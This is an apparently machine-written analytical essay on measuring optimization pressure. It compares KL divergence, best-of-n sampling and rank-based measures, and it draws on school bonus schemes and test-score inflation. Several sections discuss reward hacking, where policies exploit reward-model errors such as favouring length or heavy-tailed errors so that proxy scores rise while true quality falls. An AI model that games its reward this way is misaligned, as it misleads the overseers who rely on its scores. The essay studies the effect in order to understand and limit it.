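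If scores have very fat tails, there may be no limit to how much a given KL divergence can raise the average score. For example, if scores are at least 1 and the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, their standard deviation is only 0.87. A policy that moves one output in a thousand to scores above a million diverges from the original distribution by 0.03 nats, but raises the average score by more than 1,000 points. If scores were normally distributed, 0.03 nats could raise the average by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

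Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the *error* in a reward has heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model, despite the KL penalty. They measured the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so the problem may not affect current models much. They warn, though, that heavy tails are common in real-world applications and that future sources of reward could have them. Exam marks have a maximum, so their tails can't be heavy, but a salesperson's revenue could have heavy tails if most of it comes from a few huge deals.

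### A school programme and best-of-2

Here is an invented example. A district pays teachers $2 for every point that each of their pupils scores on an exam. Without the bonus, scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 15 points. With it, the average rises by 3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. The programme has therefore moved the scores by at least

½ · 0.2² = 0.02 nats per pupil.

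Best-of-2 sampling produces a KL divergence of 0.19 nats and, if scores are normally distributed, raises the average by 0.56 standard deviations. The smallest divergence that could produce that gain is 0.16 nats, so best-of-2 uses about a fifth more than necessary. The programme applies about a tenth as much pressure as best-of-2 when measured in nats, but about a third as much when measured by its gain.

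If the teachers respond as the model assumes, we can work out what a nat costs them. bσ is $30 and bσ/c is 0.2, so c is $150 per nat. Each pupil's higher score earns the teacher $6 and costs $3 of effort. The effort is always half of the extra pay when scores are normally distributed. To match the gain from best-of-2, the district would have to pay about $5.60 per point. Matching best-of-100, which raises scores by 2.5 standard deviations, would take about $25 per point.

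Even the minimum of 0.02 nats assumes that the marks follow a normal curve. If we know only that the marks lie between 0 and 100, the smallest σ guaranteed to work in the bound is 50, half the range. A gain of 3 points then implies at least 0.0018 nats, less than a tenth as much.

### Nobody sets the price of a nat for a teacher

The $150 value for c is the weakest number in the example. A developer chooses c before training starts, but here c was calculated from the 3-point gain it is supposed to explain. So far, the conversion has only restated a gain of 0.2 standard deviations as 0.02 nats, without predicting anything.

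A second bonus level would test whether c is constant. If c stays at $150 per nat, paying $4 per point should raise scores by 6 points and quadruple the KL divergence to 0.08 nats. If scores rise by only 4 points, the implied c at the higher bonus is $225, so c isn't constant and the figures for matching best-of-2 and best-of-100 are wrong.

The shape of the score distribution provides another test, which needs only one bonus level but also needs scores from before the programme or from schools outside it. With a KL cost and pay valued in dollars, the condition from Georgiadis and colleagues becomes

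b · s = c · ln(p/q) + constant.

The logarithm of p/q, each score's new frequency divided by its old one, should therefore rise in a straight line as the score increases, with a slope of b/c. In the example, p/q should be about 1.5 times as large at 80 points as at 50. If teachers instead concentrate on pupils just below a pass mark, the logarithm will have a bump near that mark and won't follow a straight line.

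The existing evidence on pay is discouraging. For normal scores, the model predicts that the gain is proportional to the bonus. In the key-pressing experiment by DellaVigna and Pope, multiplying the piece rate by 100 multiplied the gain by only 1.8. The model fits this result only if the price of a nat rises about 55-fold. Some of the discrepancy could arise because the baseline has a thinner upper tail than a normal distribution, or because people value each extra cent less than the one before. But each of these explanations makes the conversion depend on details that would have to be measured separately for each task.

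People may also run out of capacity. *Capacity Constraints in Principal-Agent Problems* (Clark, 2017) studies a worker who can choose any distribution whose cost is below some maximum. If the employer and the worker are both risk-neutral, the best contracts are the same as those for a worker who has no limit but whose output is scaled down by a constant factor. The employer has no reason to offer more than it takes to use up the worker's capacity. Suppose the teachers have already reached their limit at $2 per point. Paying $4 would then produce the same 3 points, and a researcher who didn't know about the limit would conclude that the price of a nat had doubled.

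For models, a limit on KL divergence and a penalty on it are easier to reconcile. Mroueh notes that the best policy under a fixed KL budget is also a tilted one, so each budget corresponds to some penalty coefficient. With normal scores and b = 1, the coefficient for a budget of K nats is σ/√(2K), so a budget of 2 nats has the same effect as a coefficient of half a standard deviation. A developer knows whether they have imposed a budget or a penalty, but someone observing teachers usually doesn't know which of the two applies.

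Divergence also may not be a sensible measure of effort. Georgiadis and colleagues assume that better distributions of results always cost more, and they point out that divergence costs violate this assumption. In the school example, a teacher who let scores fall by 3 points would also have moved 0.02 nats and would bear the same $3 cost as one who raised them by the same amount. *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability* (Krähmer, 2026) leaves divergences out of its model partly for this reason.

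The symmetry is correct for a language model, because the penalty applies in every direction. It looks odd for a teacher if c · K means physical effort, but it is easier to defend if the baseline is what the teacher would choose after weighing everything except the bonus, including professional pride and the head teacher's opinion. Bonus aside, moving away from that choice in either direction then makes the teacher worse off. This argument covers only small changes near the baseline, and it gives no reason to expect the teacher's loss from large changes to follow KL divergence in particular.

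### Scores reveal only part of the displacement

The 0.02 nats describe a change in the distribution of scores, whereas gaming is about how people get their scores. The two are related by

K(behaviour) = K(scores) + average K(behaviour, given the score).

The last term is never negative, so the divergence calculated from scores never exceeds the divergence in behaviour. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which Mroueh uses to show that the best-of-n formula is an upper bound.

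Suppose teachers in the district coached 5 percent of pupils in exam tricks before the programme and 50 percent afterwards. That change alone amounts to 0.83 nats per pupil, about 40 times the minimum implied by the scores. If nobody had been coached before, the divergence would be infinite, because coaching would have had zero probability at baseline. Researchers can avoid this problem with a language model, which gives almost every possible answer at least a tiny probability, but not with people who invent a new trick.

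The theory of the tilted worker excludes this problem by assumption. Mattsson and Weibull require that merging outcomes with the same pay does not change the cost of effort. Tilting meets this requirement because outcomes with the same pay keep their relative frequencies. If coaching produced a third of the scores of 80 before the programme, it still produces a third of them afterwards. Coaching can become more common overall, but only because high scores become more common.

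This matters a great deal for the true goal. Suppose that scores and learning are jointly normal at baseline, with a correlation of 0.7. If the programme only tilts the scores, learning must rise by 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14 standard deviations. For learning to stay flat while scores rise by the same 0.2, behaviour has to move by at least

0.2² / (2 · (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.039 nats per pupil,

about twice the minimum. Both programmes would look the same in the exam results. An overseer who calculated K from scores would get 0.02 nats for each of them, although one improves learning and the other doesn't, so this version of K can't be a sufficient index.

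### Nats per pupil, per class or per district

KL divergence adds up over independent units, so whether a bonus scheme ranks above or below sampling depends on what counts as one unit. If a modest bonus scheme moves each of 10,000 pupils by 0.02 nats, it moves the district by 200 nats. Reaching 200 nats on a single answer with best-of-n would take about 10⁸⁷ samples, far more than anyone could draw. But a chatbot that gives each of 10,000 users the better of two answers moves about 1,900 nats in total. It isn't obvious that a pupil's year at school corresponds to one answer from a chatbot.

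Pupils in the same class aren't independent either. They share a teacher, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. If any two classmates' scores have a correlation of 0.2, raising the scores of a class of 30 by 0.2 standard deviations takes at least 0.09 nats. Treating the pupils as independent would give 0.6. The correlated figure is lower because a common influence makes it less unusual for everyone in the class to do slightly better.

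*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses a much larger unit. Its agent chooses among whole policies, and K compares the probabilities of those policies before and after optimization. If a head teacher is at first equally likely to run the school in any of ten ways and then settles on one, K is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, however many pupils the school has.

Whether a divergence detects a problem can depend on what it compares. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to give insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, with a target measure that put too much weight on the cost of the insulin. At any given moment, the resulting policy was only slightly more likely than the original to give a bit less insulin, but these changes accumulated, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The divergence between the two policies' *actions*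 was small, but it was large between their *occupancy measures*, which record how often the patient is in each condition.

The researchers then penalized each kind of divergence during training and measured how well the patient did. The true reward, in thousands, was −72.6 for the original policy and −599 for training without a penalty. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the original policy. The best KL penalty on occupancy measures gave −48.9, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward directly. All figures are medians over five runs.

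Teaching is more like giving insulin than answering a single prompt, because small daily changes can add up. A teacher who spends slightly more time on test practice each day may barely differ from the baseline on any one day, but after a year the pupils could know noticeably less science. This programme would look mild if measured in nats per lesson, but might not in nats per pupil per year. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, the two kinds of divergence are equivalent, which may be why the choice of unit has attracted little attention there. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ as models take on longer conversations and use tools.

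### Other divergences give other rankings

KL divergence is only one way to measure the distance between two distributions, and the cost of effort could just as well follow another. *Reversed* KL divergence averages over the baseline's answers instead of the new policy's. *Chi-squared divergence* is

χ² = Σ p(y)²/q(y) − 1.

Mroueh derives the best-of-n formulas n − 1 − ln n for reversed KL and (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for chi-squared. Like the usual formula for K, both are upper bounds that are exact when answers never tie. The next table compares best-of-n with two bonuses that shift a normal distribution without changing its spread.

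| Case | Gain in standard deviations | KL | Reversed KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School programme | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Best-of-100 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 94 | 49 |
| Very large bonus | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8,102 |

The very large bonus applies a little more pressure than best-of-100 when measured by KL divergence, about a twentieth as much by reversed KL, and about 165 times as much by chi-squared. Reversed KL is high for best-of-100 because that method almost never returns an answer from the bottom half of the baseline's answers. Chi-squared is high for the very large bonus because the bonus makes some extremely rare scores common.

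Laidlaw and colleagues argue for chi-squared on the grounds that a target measure is most likely to fail on rare behaviour. As an output becomes more likely, its contribution to KL grows only with the logarithm of the ratio p/q, whereas its contribution to chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. Suppose a method of cheating spreads from one pupil in a million to one in a thousand. The KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, less than a third of the school programme's minimum, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1, or 25 times the programme's. An overseer worried about new forms of gaming would probably prefer to rank by chi-squared.

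Their experiments support chi-squared less strongly than they support measuring the right unit. For a language model, the best chi-squared penalty gave a true reward of 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, against 16.37 for the original model. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation among the KL runs. With occupancy measures in the diabetes simulation, switching from KL to chi-squared improved the result only from −48.9 to −47.6. In a simulated pandemic, a KL penalty gave the best result. Chi-squared was clearly better in a small game about watering tomatoes, where it scored 9.17 against 7.07 for the best KL penalty.

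Chi-squared does have one theoretical advantage, which is that it provides a guarantee about the true goal. Let r be the correlation between the target measure and the true goal at baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with both gains in baseline standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

Unlike the one for learning, this calculation doesn't assume normal distributions. It also uses measured gain and displacement together, so a large rise in the target measure is reassuring only if behaviour hasn't moved too far to produce it.

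For the school programme, again with r = 0.7, the guarantee is 0.08 standard deviations of learning if the chi-squared divergence in behaviour is no larger than the 0.04 in the scores. The guarantee disappears once the divergence in behaviour reaches 0.08. To know whether the divergence is below 0.08, the district would need to know what its teachers and pupils were doing before and after the bonus, which it can't learn from exam scores.

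## Can ranks within a baseline put both on one axis?

Converting a bonus into nats required a choice of divergence and a constant price per nat, and the evidence supports neither well. A rank within a baseline requires less. It shows how unusual a result would have been before anyone applied pressure, so "better than 90 percent of the baseline" can describe an exam mark, a sales figure or a reward-model score.

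### Yudkowsky's measure

The best-known measure of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), a blog post about how to quantify intelligence. It needs only an order of preference over outcomes and a baseline distribution. For any outcome, we find the share of baseline outcomes that are at least as good and take the logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂(share of baseline outcomes at least as good).

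The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes has 2 bits, because 2/8 of the outcomes are at least as good. Each further bit halves that share, so a one-in-a-million result has 19.9 bits.

Ranks don't depend on units because any monotone transformation of the score leaves them unchanged. If a researcher doubles every mark, squares it or takes its logarithm, the top tenth of pupils stays the same. This is useful for reward-model scores, which have no natural unit.

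Ranks also contain everything that best-of-n uses. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write Q(u) for the average true goal among baseline answers at rank u, where u is again the share of answers that score lower. The average true goal under best-of-n is then

∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Q describes the target measure and n describes the pressure. The same formula holds for any other method that doesn't favour one kind of answer over another at the same rank, if we replace n·uⁿ⁻¹ with that method's density of ranks. Two such methods with the same distribution of ranks must have the same effect on the true goal.

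That comes close to a sufficient index, but a distribution is a curve and a position on an axis is a single number. The average rank is enough only if Q is linear in u, and the average of Yudkowsky's measure is enough only if Q is linear in −log₂(1 − u). A bonus may well also favour some ways of reaching a rank over others, as when teachers raise marks by coaching instead of teaching.

### Hiring one applicant in n

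Organizations also use best-of-n. An employer who tests ten applicants and hires the top scorer is selecting a person the way best-of-10 selects an answer. Personnel psychologists call the share of applicants hired the *selection ratio*, which here is 10 percent.

The selection ratio doesn't quite determine how far above the mean the selected applicants score. If test scores are normally distributed, the best of ten applicants averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A company that hires the top 100 of 1,000 has the same selection ratio, but its recruits average about 1.75. If test scores and job performance are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, average performance rises by half as many standard deviations in each case.

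Repeated attempts by one person work the same way. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models researchers who run many variants of an experiment and report only the best benchmark score. In the model, the number of attempts, n, rises with competitive pressure and as AI makes each attempt easier, whereas in ordinary best-of-n the experimenter sets n.

A quota can also be ranked, and researchers who study goal-setting often describe a goal's difficulty by the share of people who could reach it beforehand. If 10 percent of staff met a quota before it became a target, meeting it is worth at least 3.3 bits on Yudkowsky's scale. But a quota, unlike selection, doesn't guarantee a high-ranking result. If 40 percent of staff meet it afterwards, the change in that share amounts to a KL divergence of 0.31 nats, compared with 2.3 nats if everyone does. A quota's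 percentile therefore describes the pressure applied, not the displacement that results. Selection also picks from results that already exist, whereas a quota requires the other 90 percent to find a way to produce them, and gaming may be the easiest way.

### How many draws is a bonus worth?

A more direct conversion uses the *win rate* w, the probability that a new result beats a random result from the baseline. Suppose the best of n baseline draws competes with one more baseline draw. There are n + 1 draws in total, each equally likely to be the highest, so the extra draw wins once in n + 1 times. Therefore

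w = n/(n + 1), and n = w/(1 − w).

The second equation gives an *equivalent sample count* for anything with a win rate, including a bonus. The school programme's bonus raised normally distributed scores by 0.2 standard deviations, which gives a w of 0.556 and an n of about 1.25, so it moved the average rank about as far as a quarter of an extra draw would.

The key-pressing experiment gives a rough example with real workers. Its standard errors of just under 30 points, with about 550 people per group, imply that scores had a standard deviation of roughly 700 points. If the scores were normally distributed, the piece rate of 0.1 cents would be equivalent to 1.8 draws and the rate of 10 cents to 2.9. Scores weren't normal, since many unpaid workers barely tried, but anyone with the individual scores could calculate w without that assumption.

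Ties limit the equivalent sample count. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and prove that best-of-n then has a win rate of at most n/(n + 1). In the coin example, always giving the better response has a win rate of only 75 percent, so even best-of-1,000 has an equivalent sample count of 3. Pass marks have the same effect. If 90 percent of pupils already pass, a programme that gets everyone through has a win rate of 55 percent and an equivalent sample count of 1.2, however much work it took.

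High counts are also hard to estimate. A win rate of 99 percent corresponds to 99 draws and 99.5 percent to 199, but a researcher with 1,000 comparisons could easily confuse the two.

### Rank measures disagree

The equivalent sample count and Yudkowsky's measure both use only ranks, yet they can put the same two cases in opposite orders or differ from KL divergence. The next table includes the school programme and an invented case, a leaked exam in which one pupil in 100 gets the answers in advance and scores in the top millionth of the baseline, while everyone else scores as before.

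| Case | Average of Yudkowsky's measure, in nats | KL divergence, in nats | Equivalent sample count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| School programme | 1.19 | 0.02 | 1.25 |
| Leaked exam | 1.14 | 0.08 | 1.02 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.93 | 1.40 | 10 |
| Keeping the top 10 percent | 3.30 | 2.30 | 19 |

The leak applies four times as much pressure as the school programme by KL divergence, but less by the other two measures. A rare but extreme result barely changes a win rate, because a pupil can't beat the baseline more than 100 percent of the time.

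Yudkowsky's measure averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n nats for best-of-n, which is 2.93 for n = 10. Even a single random draw averages 1 nat, because it beats some of the baseline by luck. Subtracting that nat leaves 1.93 for best-of-10, which is still above the KL divergence of 1.40. For a cut-off, the same subtraction gives exactly the KL divergence, so no fixed correction makes the two measures agree for both methods.

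The number of draws behind a result is a different measure again. Beirami and colleagues analyse a system that keeps drawing until an answer passes a threshold. If one answer in ten passes, the system needs ten draws on average and wins 95 percent of the time. Best-of-n needs 19 draws to win as often. Although the threshold system uses fewer draws on average, it diverges more from the baseline, by 2.30 nats compared with 2.00 for best-of-19.

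Readers of Yudkowsky's post made a related objection, that the measure ignores how many trials an optimizer needed. One of them later distinguished *power*, which we infer from the result, from *effort* or *pressure*, which depends on how the optimizer searches. A comment on the 2012 post *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a subtraction problem and a hard logic puzzle, set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. Both solutions then have the same number of bits, although the puzzle takes far more work.

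### Six requirements and a dead end

Perhaps a better formula could avoid these conflicts. MacDermott and a co-author (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, hoped to find one as general as Claude Shannon's measure of information, which expresses every kind of message in bits. They later listed six formal requirements for a measure that compares a new distribution with a baseline, given a numerical score for each outcome:

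- *Continuity*: small changes in the probabilities or scores change the measure only slightly.
- *No unit*: multiplying every score by a positive constant changes nothing.
- *No fixed zero*: adding a constant to every score changes nothing.
- *Zero for no gain*: the measure is zero if the average score equals the baseline average.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a higher average score gives a higher measure.
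- *Linearity*: the measure is the average of some number attached to each outcome.

They also wanted the measure to be interesting, meaning that it should tell us more than the average score already does. The formal requirements make this very difficult. By linearity, each outcome x has a number f(x), and the measure is the average of f. By strict monotonicity, ranking distributions by their average f must give the same order as ranking them by their average score. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says this is possible only if f is the score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. The requirement of zero for no gain fixes the second constant, which leaves

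measure = a · (new average score − baseline average score).

The multiplier a can depend on the baseline and the scores. If the baseline standard deviation isn't zero, setting a to 1 divided by that deviation gives ordinary measured gain, which brings the search for a new quantity back to the score itself. MacDermott and the co-author call this moderately strong evidence, but not proof, that there is no interesting measure, because a subtler choice of a might still reveal something new.

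Yudkowsky's measure meets three of the requirements (no unit, no fixed zero and linearity) but fails strict monotonicity. For example, if three equally likely outcomes score 0, 3 and 4, a policy that always reaches the middle outcome averages 3 points and 0.58 bits. A policy that reaches the worst and the best equally often averages only 2 points but 0.79 bits. The second policy gets more bits because ranks don't reflect that the middle outcome is nearly as good as the best.

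Later proposals each give something up. Scott Garrabrant, who helped devise the four-way classification of Goodhart effects, suggested dropping linearity. His measure is the smallest KL divergence between the baseline and any distribution with at least the same average score. He uses the reverse direction of KL divergence and a finite list of outcomes, but with normal scores and the usual direction, the measure equals the g²/2 nats from the school calculation. For a given baseline, it expresses the average gain on a different scale, so it depends on the spacing of the scores and not only on their ranks.

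*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the share of outcomes with a share of the baseline's average score, counted from the worst possible outcome. But the result depends on how bad the worst listed outcome is, even if it never happens. With scores of 0, 3 and 4, the middle outcome gets 0 bits, but adding a terrible outcome with zero probability raises that towards 0.58 bits, its value on Yudkowsky's original measure. Alex Altair's proposal leads to dividing the gain by the size of the baseline average, so the result depends on where the scale's zero is set.

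One reader questioned strict monotonicity. Suppose a menial job pays more than an armed robbery. Under this requirement, taking the job counts as more optimization, although getting away with the robbery is harder. MacDermott and the co-author could reply that only useful optimization deserves credit. But an overseer may want to know how much staff gained from a target and how far they went to reach it, and one number can't always show both.

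### Equal selection can be harmless or ruinous

Ranks discard the size of errors in the target measure, which is the most serious problem with using them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defines pressure as the top share α of outcomes kept when selecting on the target measure, and plots the true goal against log₂(1/α), which is Yudkowsky's scale. Maier and colleagues took their definition of pressure from this paper.

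In the basic model, the target measure is the true goal plus an independent error. For example, suppose the true goal is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between the target measure and the goal is then 0.94, whatever the shape of the error's distribution. The table shows the average true goal after selection for three distributions: normal, exponential, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x falls in proportion to 1/x^2.5.

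| Share kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 4 percent | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Top 1 percent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Top 0.1 percent | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Top one in a million | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

When the top 4 percent are selected, the three target measures look about equally good. When only the top one in a million are selected, the first is nearly perfect and the third is almost worthless, although the amount of selection is the same for each measure.

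A very high score needs a high true goal, a large error or both. With normal errors, large ones become rare so quickly that the most likely explanation still includes a high goal. With exponential errors, each additional 0.1 of error is less likely by the same factor, so raising the threshold beyond 1 gives no further information about the goal. With a power law, an error of 17 is almost as likely as one of 16. The extreme scores then come from extreme errors, and the average goal returns to what it was without selection.

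Gui and colleagues prove this pattern for goals with an upper limit. The shape of the tail determines whether the true goal eventually returns to its starting point, and the correlation affects only when this happens. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for goals without an upper limit, assuming the error is independent of the goal. As the selection threshold rises, the goal keeps rising indefinitely if the error's tail is light enough, but returns to the baseline average if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's.

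An experiment can easily stop too early to detect the difference. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with n up to 512, the true goal declined at every correlation they tried when the errors had very heavy tails. With a milder heavy tail, it was still rising at n = 512, even though in theory it must eventually fall.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, keeping at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least the top 49 percent, and safely selecting only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is much too strict for the power-law example. The correlation there is 0.94, so selection would stop at the top 35 percent, where the average goal can't exceed 0.83, but the top 4 percent averages 0.91.

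Gui and colleagues show that best-of-n can do worse than random selection even when errors are normal rather than heavy-tailed. This can happen if the errors vary most among the worst answers, because those answers then get the highest scores. In one such simulation, the target measure still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83 percent of the time.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In one of its cases, large errors tend to accompany poor outcomes, and as the score threshold rises, the average goal above it falls towards zero faster when the error has a lighter tail. In the paper's formulas, the average goal above a high threshold m and the share of outcomes above it both shrink as (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. The average goal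 among the top share α of outcomes is therefore about α, whatever the value of b. Using ranks in this case removes the difference between tails, which came only from the spacing of the scores.

Selection by rank also limits how quickly extreme errors can raise the score. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for one broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the average reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n. Training with a KL penalty has no such limit. Even under best-of-n, though, performance on the true goal may still return towards its starting level as n grows.

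Gui and colleagues looked for these failures in 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of them involving code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average. With one reward model, the share of correct programs peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With another, the share fell with every additional answer, by 16.5 points in total. For most combinations, drawing 32 answers caused no such problem.

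The sufficient-index test allows the curve to vary with the target measure, so different results at the same n don't by themselves violate it. But they do mean that nobody can transfer a safe level of selection from a school to a language model, or even from one reward model to another, without knowing how the errors behave in each. Maier and colleagues think nobody can know this in advance, which seems too pessimistic for tasks where someone can check the answers. Gui and colleagues used half their data to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points over always using 32 draws. But such a check covers only the values of n that someone has tried.

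### Which baseline?

A rank also depends on the population used to calculate it. The school programme raised scores by 3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations among pupils. If school averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same rise is 0.6 standard deviations among schools. Switching from pupils to schools would then raise the programme's measure from 1.25 draws to 2 without any change in behaviour.

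A language model's baseline usually consists of answers that one model could give to one prompt. An employee baseline often consists of results from different people. The best of ten teachers has the same rank as one teacher's best lesson out of ten, but the ranking of teachers also reflects lasting differences in skill, which a bonus can't produce quickly.

Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about where a baseline should come from. If the owner of a room gives it a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without a robot, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. It would score more if the owner had been surer of a mess. Some readers disliked a measure of the robot that depends on the owner's beliefs. Another pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the measure partly describes the surroundings. One reply was that a controlled experiment could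 replace the beliefs. The experimenter would prepare the same messy room twice and leave the robot out once. The 50 comparison schools in Kenya served the same purpose as the room without the robot.

The baseline also changes as people adapt. Last year's results under a bonus scheme already include last year's gaming, so a researcher who uses them as the baseline will miss that gaming. A changed baseline causes little trouble for best-of-n, because the counts multiply. Choosing the best of 10 answers from a system that already returns the best of 10 is the same as choosing the best of 100 from the original model.

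Finally, a small baseline can't measure strong pressure. With results from 1,000 teachers, the rarest observable rank is one in 1,000, or about 10 bits. If a teacher beats everyone in the baseline, the observed share who did at least as well is zero, and Yudkowsky's measure is infinite. Researchers can draw far more samples from a model, and the 60,000 in the OpenAI experiments allow ranks of up to almost 16 bits. To rank a teacher's result beyond 10 bits, a researcher would have to assume a shape for the tail of the scores.

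## Can the measured score itself serve as the axis?

Every overseer can see how far the rewarded score has risen without knowing the full baseline distribution or making an assumption about its tail. A simpler plot could therefore show the measured gain on the horizontal axis and the change in the true goal on the vertical axis, leaving out bonuses, sample counts, training steps and K. If every kind of pressure traced the same curve on this plot, the measured gain would be a sufficient index of pressure.

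### Gold scores plotted against proxy scores

Gao and colleagues drew this plot for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. They reasoned that the proxy reward model's score is a natural measure of how much optimization has taken place, because both methods directly optimize it. The two methods looked much more alike than they had on a KL axis, but they still differed. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, so it needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n. It then peaked at a higher gold score.

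Strictly, then, the measured gain fails the test even for these two methods, but it comes much closer than K does. It does worse than K across KL penalties. Runs with different penalties shared one curve when gold score was plotted against K, but they fall on separate curves when it is plotted against the measured gain, because a penalty raised the proxy score without improving the gold score.

### Noise alone gives a straight line

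In the simple regressional case, the score S is the true goal X plus an independent error Z, with both normally distributed. The covariance of X with S is then just Var(X), because Z contributes nothing to it, and the line that best predicts X from S has the slope

b = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

We can therefore write

X = average X + b · (S − average S) + e,

where e is the part of the goal that the score doesn't predict. For normal variables, e is independent of S. Choosing answers by their score then leaves the average of e at zero, and

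change in average X = b · (change in average S).

This linear relation holds for best-of-n at any n, for a cut-off and for a tilted policy, as long as the method treats answers with equal scores alike. In this model, the measured gain is therefore a sufficient index. If the error varies as much as the goal, b is 0.5, and half of every extra measured point is a real gain toward the goal. Gao and colleagues show that the relation also holds approximately if the errors are small and bounded instead of normal.

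Variances can't be negative, so b is positive and the true goal never falls as the score rises. The falling gold scores at OpenAI must therefore have another cause, such as heavy-tailed errors or extremal failures, which Gao and colleagues consider the main cause. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

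Noise can't explain the larger early gap in reinforcement learning either, because both methods used the same reward models, so the line would be the same for both. Perhaps best-of-n benefits only from errors that happen to occur among the n answers to a prompt, whereas training can teach the model to consistently exploit an error that recurs across prompts, such as too much credit for length.

If the relationship between the score and the true goal is curved, the average score no longer determines the average goal. Suppose that answers s standard deviations above the mean score are worth 0.8s − 0.2s² on average. A tilted policy and best-of-27 can both raise the average score by 2 standard deviations, but tilting raises the average true goal by 0.80 and best-of-27 raises it by 0.95. Tilting keeps the baseline's wide spread of scores, so more of its answers have very high scores, where the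 score overstates the true goal most.

### Score inflation in schools

Education researchers make the same comparison with two tests. They call a gain on a rewarded test *inflated* if it overstates what pupils have learned, and they check for this with a lower-stakes *audit test*. Koretz (2015) explains in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* that a test covers only a small sample of a subject, so pupils who have really learned more of the subject should also do better on a different sample.

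Koretz describes two ways scores become inflated without outright cheating. *Reallocation* moves teaching time towards material that the test emphasizes, and *coaching* exploits incidental features of the questions. Over four years, four of New York's five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation asked pupils to pick the largest of four such numbers. A teacher could coach pupils to choose the number with the largest exponent, using the largest coefficient to break ties, without teaching them what an exponent is.

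Koretz treats the test and the subject as two weighted sums of the same elements of performance. Let wᵢ be an element's weight in the test, vᵢ its weight in the subject and Δᵢ the change in pupils' performance on it. The share of the gain that carries over is then

carried-over share = Σ vᵢΔᵢ / Σ wᵢΔᵢ.

Suppose a test covers half of a subject. If better teaching raises performance by 10 points in both halves, the gain across the whole subject is 100 percent of the gain on the test. If teachers instead neglect the untested half, so that the tested half rises by 10 points and the other half falls by 4, the whole subject improves by only 3 points, or 30 percent of the gain on the test. The test score rises by 10 points in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from the measured gain alone.

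Kentucky provides an unusually clean comparison because its legislature required the state tests to reflect the frameworks of NAEP, the national test. Two years after the state introduced high-stakes tests in the early 1990s, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a RAND report by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, found that after three years the gains in fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics were roughly four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

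The gap between gains on the state test and on NAEP was smaller in Texas. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared fourth-grade reading scores in 1994 and 1998. On NAEP, white pupils gained 0.13 standard deviations and pupils of colour gained 0.15. On the state test, gains ranged from 0.31 for white pupils to 0.49 for the group that improved most.

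Chicago's school district began using the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to decide which pupils to hold back and which schools to put on probation. Brian Jacob studied the policy and reported in *High Stakes in Chicago* (Education Next) that by 2000, Iowa test scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher in mathematics, and 0.2 higher in reading, than earlier trends and changes in the student population would predict. A separate state test with lower stakes showed little or no effect relative to its own earlier trend.

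| Rewarded test | Gain on that test | Gain on the other test | Carried-over share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, reward formula | 0.22 | About 0 | About 0% |
| Kentucky, reading | About 0.75 | 0 | 0% |
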